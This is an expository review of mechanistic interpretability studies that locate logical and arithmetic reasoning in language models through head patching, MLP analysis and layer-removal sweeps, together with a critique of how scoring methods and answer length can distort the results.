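| Rule selection | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With all heads working, Llama got about 50% of steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. Disabling all three groups, about 3% of the heads, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. But disabling only the rule-selection group, about 1% of the heads, had almost the same effect in every model except phi-4. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the three groups matter only in combination. It also doesn't show that decision heads alone are responsible, because each group contains reading heads too.

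The damage depended on which heads the researchers disabled. Disabling 3% of heads at random had little effect, and disabling random heads from the same layers also did much less damage than disabling the selected ones.

The result on MMLU, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, was less clear. Disabling one group of heads barely affected Qwen3-8B and phi-4 but lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen3-4B, especially when the rule-selection group was disabled. Disabling all three groups lowered MMLU scores further, though much less than scores on logic tasks. The heads evidently matter more for deduction than for general knowledge, but they aren't used only for deduction.

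Three of the models still formatted their proofs correctly at least 89.6% of the time, but the proofs used the wrong premises and rules. Qwen3-4B formatted its proofs correctly only 8.8% of the time. On ProntoQA, an established logic benchmark, Llama scored zero because it kept generating text without reaching an answer, which isn't clearly a failure of deduction. In one example with ordinary sentences, phi-4 could no longer use the information in the prompt. So these heads may mainly find information in the prompt, which a proof requires at every step and an MMLU question requires less. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that zeroing heads can create abnormal states, which may account for some of the damage.

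### Smaller circuits for logic

*A Implies B* (2024) reports a circuit of only 13 heads that chooses the first letter of a much shorter proof. A typical prompt gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks whether C is true. The proof should start with "A", or with "D" if the question is about E. The researchers swapped states between such prompts in Gemma-2-9B and found four families of heads in layers 19 to 30. One family finds the relevant rule, another moves that information to the end of the prompt, a third finds the relevant fact, and the last picks the letter to write.

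To test the circuit, they ran the original question while fixing all heads outside the circuit to their outputs for the altered question. The circuit's 13 heads gave 94% of the normal logit difference. Fixing every head gave −100%, meaning that the wrong letter's logit exceeded the right one's by as much as the right one's normally exceeds the wrong one's. Also fixing one family of the circuit's heads gave −97% for the heads that find the rule, −40% for those that move it, 17% for those that find the fact and −111% for those that pick the letter.

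The paper concludes that every family is critical. However, the scale runs from −100% to 100%, so the score of 17% without the fact-finding heads corresponds to a recovery of (0.17 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.585, or more than half of the effect.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar families of heads, although some fact-finding heads in Gemma-2-27B affect the output directly rather than through the heads that pick the letter. Three-layer transformers trained specifically on these problems solved them almost perfectly even though their components mixed the steps together, so a model can solve the task without such a clear division of labour.

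Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They gave the model the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the correct answer, and B. Some heads raise the score of B because it followed "A are" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, a head in layer 11 lowers B's score, and later heads carry C to the last position. When the researchers kept the circuit and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model performed as well as normal. Removing the circuit reduced performance.

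The circuit worked less well with real words. It restored much of the performance on syllogisms with true premises, such as "All men are humans", but not on those with false ones, such as "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads bring in world knowledge, which interferes with the circuit. They also tested 15 valid forms of syllogism and found the circuit necessary and sufficient for five, including all four on which the model's accuracy was at least 60%.

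This mechanism may involve little deduction. To prefer C to B, the model only has to avoid the letter that links the two premises, which it can recognize because it is repeated. GPT-2 small does something similar in the indirect object task, where it avoids the repeated name. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and contrast it with how human experts apply rules of inference.

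### Arithmetic relies more on MLPs

In these logic tasks, the model selects a letter that is already in the prompt, which attention heads can do by copying. Consistent with this, *A Implies B* found only a limited role for MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues examined only attention. MLPs matter much more for sums, where the answer usually isn't in the prompt.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave models questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and replaced individual MLP and attention outputs with those from a question with different numbers. In GPT-J, the last-token MLPs in the last 14 of the 28 layers accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

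These MLPs could have been carrying either the two numbers or their sum. To test which, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The MLPs' share fell to 4.4%, while mostly the same attention layers still had the largest effects. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that MLPs around layers 19 and 20 add information about the result. The same MLPs had a share of only 8.7% when the model had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact.

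The researchers also trained Pythia 2.8B on sums with three numbers. As the model learned the task, its accuracy rose to about 40% and its late MLPs became more important, with their share rising from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, narrowed down the components that GPT-J uses for addition. Restoring 20 of its 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of restoring them all, and restoring 11 of its 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of restoring them all. When the researchers kept only 1% of the neurons and replaced the others with their averages, the model completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

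They also propose how the calculation works. The model represents a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, with coordinates

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the size component help determine the rest of the answer.

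In GPT-J, heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of their sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so that step remains a hypothesis. The representation of the sum had a weaker causal role in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models they studied.

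*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied the four basic arithmetic operations and found what it calls a "bag of heuristics". Its circuit for Llama3-8B has a faithfulness of 96%, but it contains every MLP, along with 6 attention heads (20 for multiplication). Within the MLPs, only about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer of the model's second half were needed at the last token for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

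Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer. Disabling neurons for several relevant patterns together lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero. The mechanism is therefore localized in that it uses few neurons, but distributed in that these neurons span half the layers and each contributes only a little.

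The two papers disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm. Their descriptions may overlap, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 2 could be one of many heuristics or part of a calculation on the circle with T = 10. They agree more about location. Using probes, Nikankin and colleagues found that the answer to simple arithmetic problems first becomes readable at the last token in layer 16 of 32 for Llama3-8B, 39 of 80 for Llama3-70B and 17 of 28 for GPT-J, which is roughly half to three fifths of the way through the models.

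The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. The 40.2% is a share of the summed effects of single MLPs, the 83.9% compares some heads with all heads, and the 96% measures how well a circuit works on problems that the full model already solves.

### Failures on reworded problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used patching to locate failures on GSM8K. They reworded 677 problems without changing their meaning, by replacing names or changing number formats (such as "$5" to "5 dollars"). Mistral-7B solved the original problem but failed the reworded one in 45.1% of cases, compared with 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

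For 60 of these failures in each model, the researchers took the states from the original problem and copied them into the reworded one at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. This recovered the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. In a separate test, they set the output of one attention or MLP sublayer to zero and checked whether the answer became correct.

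Han and colleagues use both tests to define three types of failure, each based on a single model. Failures are localized if patching recovers more than half of them, as in Llama-3. If patching recovers fewer than a tenth, the failures are distributed when zeroing attention rescues more cases than zeroing MLPs, as in Mistral, and entangled when zeroing MLPs rescues more, as in Qwen.

The models clearly respond differently, but the method may cause some of the difference. If a reworded problem differs from the original only in a name, and both names have the same number of tokens, patching the name at the lowest layers recreates the original problem. This should recover nearly every case in any model, so failures on such problems can't easily explain a result of 0 out of 60.

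Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can also change the number of tokens and shift the rest of the text. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers matched positions after such a shift. Matching errors could affect the three models differently, since they don't all split numbers into tokens the same way.

The zeroing test also casts doubt on the claim that Mistral's and Qwen's failures can't be corrected at any single point. Zeroing one attention sublayer rescued 27 of Mistral's 60 failures and 24 of Qwen's. Zeroing one MLP rescued 21 and 29, respectively. A failure counted as rescued if zeroing worked in at least one layer, so some rescues may be due to chance.

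In Llama-3, zeroing an MLP rescued 46 of the 60 failures, and on average about five MLPs worked for each problem. If the failures came from one narrow place, zeroing should work at only a few layers. Llama-3's wrong answers may be easy to change, whichever layer the researchers disturb. A useful control would be to zero the same sublayers on problems the model had solved and count how many right answers become wrong.

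Repair rarely succeeded, even for the localized failures. Han and colleagues added the average difference between the original and reworded states, which corrected 27 of 222 failures in Llama-3 (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%). Retraining a few layers did no better, and directly editing MLP weights in Qwen made the results slightly worse. Patching has an advantage over these repairs because it uses states from a successful run on the same problem, which a repair doesn't have. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't mean that permanently changing the same layer would fix the model.

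### From templates to open-ended reasoning

In the tasks above, apart from Han's word problems, the prompt supplies the relevant facts or numbers and usually little else. The model doesn't have to decide which quantities to work out, notice that an approach has failed, or check its own result. Arithmetic and logic studies also often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, which excludes cases where the mechanism fails.

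Patching is hard to apply to freely written solutions because two solutions soon diverge, so the tenth token of one no longer corresponds to the tenth token of the other. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the text of both proofs and making them equally long. Their circuits explain how a model chooses the next token of a given proof, but not how it would choose between different ways of solving a problem.

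*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention heads at successive positions in a generated chain of thought, then groups the effects by part of speech. Disabling the heads it identified interfered with the model's ability to keep its reasoning on track, produce numbers, settle on an answer and separate the worked examples from the question. These effects overlapped, and the paper describes the result as "distributed reasoning-support sub-circuits" rather than a single circuit with one head for each step.

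## Removing one layer at a time: what the sweeps find

Unlike activation patching, removing a layer doesn't require a second, matching text, so researchers can use it on solutions that a model writes freely. They remove one layer, run the altered model on a benchmark such as GSM8K, and count the correct answers.

### The procedure and the curve

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, ran such a sweep on mathematics. They followed these steps for each model:

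1. Run the benchmark on the intact model.
2. Set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero.
3. Run the benchmark again and record the accuracy.
4. Restore the layer and move on to the next one.

Some researchers remove a layer by setting its weights to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Others get the same effect by passing the layer's input straight to its output. They don't retrain the model before testing it, so the later layers can't adapt to the missing layer.

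The sweep plots the following number against depth:

damage(l) = accuracy of the intact model − accuracy without layer l

The damage from removing a layer includes the loss of its own output and any errors that the altered stream causes in later layers, minus whatever those layers make up for. It measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the layer when every other layer is in place, not the layer's share of the work. If removing only layer 15 lowers accuracy by 60% and removing only layer 18 also lowers it by 60%, the two losses add up to 120%, so they can't be shares of a whole.

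Small bumps in the curve mean little because Nepal and colleagues used 1,000 GSM8K problems and the 500 problems in MATH500. When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 problems and 2.2 with 500, so a drop of three points could be noise, though a drop of 60 can't be.

### Critical layers for mathematics

Nepal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Qwen's accuracy on both math benchmarks collapsed when they removed layer 23, and fell less when they removed one of its neighbours. Llama's accuracy collapsed mostly when they removed layer 15 or layer 18. Removing a critical layer typically lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. Layer 23 is more than four fifths of the way up Qwen's stack, while layers 15 and 18 are near the middle of Llama's.

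The researchers repeated the sweep on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions such as who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister. The largest drops in accuracy were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. These figures presumably leave out the earliest layers, because removing one of those leaves the model unable to write coherent text. The researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers and factual recall does not. However, a math solution needs several correct steps in a row and a trivia answer needs only one, so equal damage to each step would also reduce accuracy more on the math.

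Each model came in four variants: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, a version distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical in all four, and also across all five difficulty levels and all seven subject categories of MATH500. Nepal and colleagues infer that pre-training creates the critical layers and that later training leaves them in place.

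The four variants are not independent confirmations, because later training starts from existing weights. If layer 23 does something that every solution needs, such as multiplication, later training is unlikely to move that function to another layer. The result still suggests that a sweep on a base model can predict which layers will be fragile in its reasoning-trained variants.

In the instruction-tuned models, the researchers also removed each layer's attention and MLP separately. At layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama, both parts contributed to the drop. At layer 18 in Llama, removing attention had almost no effect, while removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, so the MLP is the critical component there. This fits the arithmetic studies, in which MLPs supplied the results of sums. Nikankin and colleagues found that the answer to a simple sum first becomes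 readable at layer 16 in the closely related Llama3-8B.

To explore why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues looked at how the model groups tokens. They sorted the token states after the first layer into 50 clusters, did the same at every later layer, and compared each grouping C with the first one, D:

NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

H is the entropy of a grouping, which is higher when tokens are spread evenly over many clusters. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing a token's cluster in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. Normalized mutual information (NMI) ranges from 0 for independent groupings to 1 for identical ones.

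On math text, NMI fell sharply at layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers. On trivia text, it stayed high across all layers. The researchers conjecture that early clusters each group one kind of token, such as numbers, and that the critical layers mix these kinds as the model relates numbers to operations.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It used one long prompt of 14 math problems with their solutions and another of 20 trivia questions with their answers. The model only read the prompts and didn't solve anything. The results may be specific to this format, and putting unrelated problems in one prompt may have affected the clusters. The researchers also suggest that NMI stays high on trivia because the text contains fewer kinds of token. If so, the contrast between the tasks may reflect the text more than any reasoning. They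 would like to repeat the analysis while a model writes out a solution.

### Robustness on ordinary text

These collapses seem to conflict with Lad and colleagues' finding that models keep 72% to 95% of their top predictions when a layer is deleted or two adjacent layers are swapped. Lad and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Deleting or swapping the first layer made every model spread its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, although the GPT-2 models mostly withstood it.

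Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Apparently, a middle layer's output is still useful when the layer runs one position earlier or later.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model that keeps 95% of its top predictions would still change about ten tokens in a 200-token solution. Most of those changes may be harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. Removing a layer that matters only for digits would barely change averages over ordinary text.

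Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compared several kinds of task under the same interventions. In Llama2-7B, removing one layer had a similar profile to the one Lad and colleagues found, with severe damage at the early layers and little in the middle. The researchers then took a group of middle layers and did one of the following:

- skipped the whole group
- ran it in reverse or random order
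- ran its layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging their outputs

Performance mostly declined gradually as the group of layers grew. Skipping the same fraction of layers caused a similar decline in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

Scores on GSM8K and ARC (a set of science exam questions) fell fastest under most of these changes. When the layers ran in parallel, GSM8K was the only benchmark whose score didn't fall gradually. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the order of the layers because some of it happens step by step within a single forward pass.

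One of their examples suggests a narrower explanation. The problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers running in parallel, the model wrote down the right multiplications but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J does addition in several steps at successive depths, and parallel layers can't carry out such a sequence because none of them receives the others' output. One example doesn't establish that arithmetic explains the whole decline on GSM8K, but the step that depends on layer order could be the multiplication rather than the planning.

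### Deleting blocks of deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers to find out how many a model can do without. To choose a block of n layers, they measured how much the block changes the direction of the residual stream at the last token:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of the block's input and output)

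A d of 0 means the output points in the same direction as the input, and a d of 0.5 means the two are perpendicular. A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives d ≈ 0.10. The researchers averaged d over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and usually retrained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, although the final layer changed the stream a lot.

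Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, stayed nearly flat as more layers were deleted, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after deleting 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. On GSM8K, however, Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of deletion.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations, that the deeper layers are important for reasoning or that they are important for writing any long answer. To decide between them, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of deletions, which they took as initial evidence that the deeper layers are important for reasoning.

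This evidence is fairly weak. The intact model scored about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and 69% without it, so the reasoning may have contributed little to its answers. The other task they count as reasoning is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. HellaSwag scores also fell with any deletion, but Sun and colleagues treat it as a "semantic" task and contrast it with reasoning. If HellaSwag isn't a reasoning task, the drop in scores suggests that the deeper layers do something less specific than reasoning.

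The method of choosing layers matters too. A small average distance on ordinary web text means that a block does little for most tokens, but it could still be essential for a few, such as the digits in a calculation. So even if MMLU scores hold up when these layers are removed, that doesn't show the layers are redundant.

Retraining doesn't fully restore the models' mathematical ability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted groups of layers and then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the deletion. Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral-7B to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. If the deletion had only created a mismatch between the layers on either side of it,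 this training should have restored more of the accuracy. The remaining layers can apparently take over only some of the lost computation, at least with this amount of training.

### Studies that find other locations

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. But its table of consistently specialized layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning and 15 layers for recall, including layers 17, 19 and 25. Neurons that preferred reasoning clustered around layer 22, so even within this study the apparent location of reasoning depends on the statistic used.

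The researchers chose these layers by comparing activity on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, without removing anything. One recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is longer and structured differently, which could itself change the activity.

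In a later test, they disabled the layers, heads and neurons they had linked to reasoning. Reasoning accuracy fell by 14% and recall by 3%. With 30 reasoning questions, a drop of 14 percentage points is about four answers. They disabled all the components together, so the test can't show which layers mattered.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, place reasoning in the late layers. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text, but ran the reasoning sweep on GSM8K and MATH500 without images. They skipped one layer at a time and limited each answer to 128 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. Errors increased most when they skipped layers in the last third of the stack, layers 19 to 27. They describe the thirds as a rough frame of reference and state that a large effect shows a layer is necessary, not that it is sufficient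 or solely responsible.

They then tested whether reinforcement learning improves the model through these layers. They froze one third of the stack during training and report that freezing the late third removes the gains. Their scores on text-only math don't support this. The model scored 26 before reinforcement learning and 34 after it, whether or not the late third was frozen. It scored 36 with the early third frozen and 38 with the middle third frozen.

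Copying layers from trained models into their untrained versions also gave mixed results. Across three training recipes, copying only the late third of the layers changed the text-only math score by −5, +4 and +3 points, while copying only the early third changed it by −5, +19 and +4. Skipping layers shows which ones the existing model depends on, but these experiments suggest that further training can improve reasoning through other layers.

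*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components, another way to carry information along a text. Removing all attention from the middle third of the layers reduced GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero, and the paper infers that this attention is specifically critical for mathematical reasoning. But removing the state-space components from the early third reduced GSM8K accuracy to 2% and also cut MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. So a collapse on GSM8K can be part of much more general damage.

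| Study | Model | Task | Intervention | Most affected or specialized layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Zero one layer | Layer 23 of 28 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Zero one layer | Layers 15 and 18 of 32 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Skip one layer | Layers 19 to 27 of 28 |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Language puzzles, short inferences | Compare activity | Layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28 |
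| *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* | Falcon-H1 | GSM8K | Remove attention from one third | Middle third |
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | GSM8K, HellaSwag | Delete a block | Deeper layers |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-7B | GSM8K, ARC | Skip or rearrange middle layers | Middle layers as a group |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | Ordinary text | Delete or swap layers | First and last layers |

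Some of this disagreement comes from the methods, since comparing activity and deleting a block measure different things. But Nepal and colleagues used the same procedure and benchmarks on Qwen and Llama and still found different depths. Shrestha and colleagues extended the one-layer sweep to Mistral-7B and to programming problems, and the sharp drops again occurred at different layers depending on the model and the task. These results provide no evidence of a standard depth at which language models do mathematics. The closest match, layer 23 in one model and layers 19 to 27 in another, is between two Qwen2.5 models.

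### From damage to location

Removing layer 1 from the Qwen models, or the first two layers from the Llama models, leaves a model that can't write coherent text, and its math accuracy collapses. This collapse doesn't show that reasoning happens in those layers, because removing them would damage any other kind of writing just as much.

Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In their account, it converts each token's starting vector into the form that the rest of the network uses, so removing it leaves the later layers with almost no usable information about the current token. In the sweep by Nepal and colleagues, most of the damage in early layers came from removing the MLPs. Removing only the MLP from layer 1 in Qwen or layer 2 in Llama caused complete failure, while removing only the attention part did less harm.

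Even a single early attention head can matter this much. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling one chosen head cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in a second, 7-billion-parameter model. As a control, the researchers disabled three randomly chosen early heads in the second model, one at a time. Disabling two of them had little effect, but disabling the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The researchers draw no conclusion about reasoning, partly because they didn't check whether the damaged models could still produce a properly formatted answer.

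A collapse in accuracy is therefore evidence about reasoning only if other abilities survive. This is largely true of the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found. Without layer 23, Qwen still writes fluently and answers most of the trivia questions it could answer before. Shrestha and colleagues found that repetition in the text stayed mostly normal near the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the text much more repetitive but didn't hurt task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

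But a model that writes fluently can still get a problem wrong for reasons other than faulty reasoning. Nepal and colleagues asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and decided to divide 120 by 0.4. It got 2,400 instead of 300, and after another faulty division it answered 30 hours instead of 5. Without layer 15, Llama also set up the problem correctly, but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Both models chose suitable operations in a sensible order, which is arguably the reasoning part of the task, but divided incorrectly.

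Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama's arithmetic directly with 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They checked only the first token of the answer, so mistakes could not build up over a long solution. Removing layers near the middle still reduced accuracy sharply, and these layers matched the ones whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K. They conclude that many of the GSM8K errors come directly from impaired arithmetic.

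When Shrestha and colleagues removed Qwen's layer 23, the model made many more errors in matching parentheses in computer code, so this layer isn't only for arithmetic either. It may support several exact operations that math and programming need but trivia and summaries mostly don't. The sweeps show the layer is necessary for such operations, but they can't show that the model plans its solutions there. Researchers could learn more from a sweep by giving the damaged models a calculator and measuring how much of the performance drop remains.

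## How scoring, answer length and the kind of damage change the result

Layer-removal studies use different models and tasks. They also differ in how researchers score answers, what length of answer they ask for and how they damage layers, and researchers often report only the layer with the largest effect. Any of these choices can make a layer look specific to reasoning when it isn't, or hide one that is.

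### Choosing an answer or writing one

Researchers commonly score multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU in one of two ways. In likelihood scoring, they take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer, and a program extracts the chosen option from the text.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the damaged models on MMLU in both ways. With likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers, but with generation scoring it also fell substantially when they removed middle or deep layers. The questions and damaged models were the same, so the scoring method alone changed how important the deep layers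 appeared.

Math results also differ widely between likelihood scoring and written answers. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test that Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by at most 6 to 8 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the same model writes out a solution, the most damaging removals lowered it by 60 points or more. The benchmarks contain different problems, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

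Likelihood scoring can hide severe damage. Suppose the right option is A, and a damaged model gives 2% to A, 1% to B, 0.5% each to C and D, and the remaining 96% to words that make no sense there. Likelihood scoring counts this as correct because A is more likely than B, C or D. If the model had to write its answer, it would almost always write nonsense.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B after removing eight attention sublayers. The option letters were mostly not among the model's most probable tokens, but the best-scoring letter often stayed the same. They also derive an approximation for how far damage shifts the model's predictions:

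shift ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

Δz is the change in each token's score, and the variance gives more weight to tokens that were probable before the damage. T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If damage raises every score equally, the variance is zero and the predictions stay the same. If it raises the scores of some probable tokens and lowers those of others, the predictions can change a lot. A multiple-choice answer is still marked correct as long as the right option stays ahead of the other three.

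He and colleagues also removed eight attention sublayers or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B. The table shows some of the resulting scores.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Intact | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Likelihood | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (math) | Generation | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Generation | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
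| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Generation | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

Removing the eight MLPs also left the model hardly able to answer factual questions when it had to write the answer. Someone who compared only MMLU and GSM8K would miss this and might conclude that the MLPs are needed for reasoning but not for knowledge, so researchers should score the reasoning task and its comparison task in the same way.

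Another common measure of damage is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts ordinary text. An independent write-up from January 2026, *When Less is More*, removed each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and measured both perplexity and GSM8K accuracy. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, at −0.083 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral.

In Llama, two opposite patterns in how layer removal affects perplexity and math scores may cancel out. Removing either of the first two layers or the last one ruined both perplexity and the GSM8K score. Among the other layers, some that barely affected perplexity mattered a lot for math. Removing one of layers 8 to 12 raised perplexity by about 1 from a baseline of 15.3, but lowered the GSM8K score by 17 to 28 points. Removing one of layers 22 to 29 raised perplexity more, by 1.4 to 2.5, but lowered the GSM8K score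 by at most 7 points. Deleting the layers that affect perplexity least would therefore remove some of the layers that matter most for math.

### Long answers multiply small errors

Suppose a math solution needs n correct steps in a row, and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The solution is then correct with probability pⁿ. The table shows how this probability changes if removing a layer lowers p from 0.99 to 0.95.

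| Steps | Intact model | Damaged model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 46 |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 36 |

The damage per step is the same in every row, but a 20-step problem loses 46 points while a one-step question loses only 4. The layer would therefore look essential for reasoning and almost irrelevant for factual recall. This effect could explain part of the 60% to 80% drops that Nepal and colleagues found on math. Over ten steps, accuracy falls from 90% to 20% when per-step accuracy falls only from 99% to 85%. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

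Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested models on much longer answers. They removed layers from Qwen3-8B, starting with those that changed the residual stream least. MMLU accuracy declined gradually. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions can run to thousands of tokens, accuracy fell sharply after they removed one layer and was near zero after they removed 10%.

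Intact models gave more correct answers as their thinking limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-8B still improved with one layer missing, but its accuracy stayed nearly flat with two or three missing. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, lost most of the benefit of longer thinking with only one layer missing.

Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B repeated a long passage at least ten times in 83% of its answers, up from 30%. Retraining on written solutions almost eliminated these loops, but accuracy stayed far below that of the intact model, so repetition wasn't the only problem. Penalizing repeated tokens lowered accuracy, which is hard to interpret because a correct solution also has to repeat its numbers.

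Wang and colleagues then removed each layer in turn and found that almost all of them mattered on AIME24. They conclude that reasoning relies on contributions from layers throughout the model. Long answers could produce the same result even if reasoning were not distributed this way. If removing a layer lowers the chance of a correct step from 99.9% to 99.5%, accuracy over 300 steps falls from 74% to 22%. Removing almost any layer might do that much harm, even if it only makes the model slightly worse at writing. A long task can therefore make one layer look special or every layer look important, depending on how the damage per step varies with depth.

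AIME24 problems are also harder than MMLU questions, so the comparison can't separate length from difficulty or from reasoning. A better experiment would damage the same layer and compare four tasks:

| | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasoning** | Copy one item from the prompt | Copy twenty items in order |
| **Reasoning** | Apply one rule | Apply twenty rules in a row |

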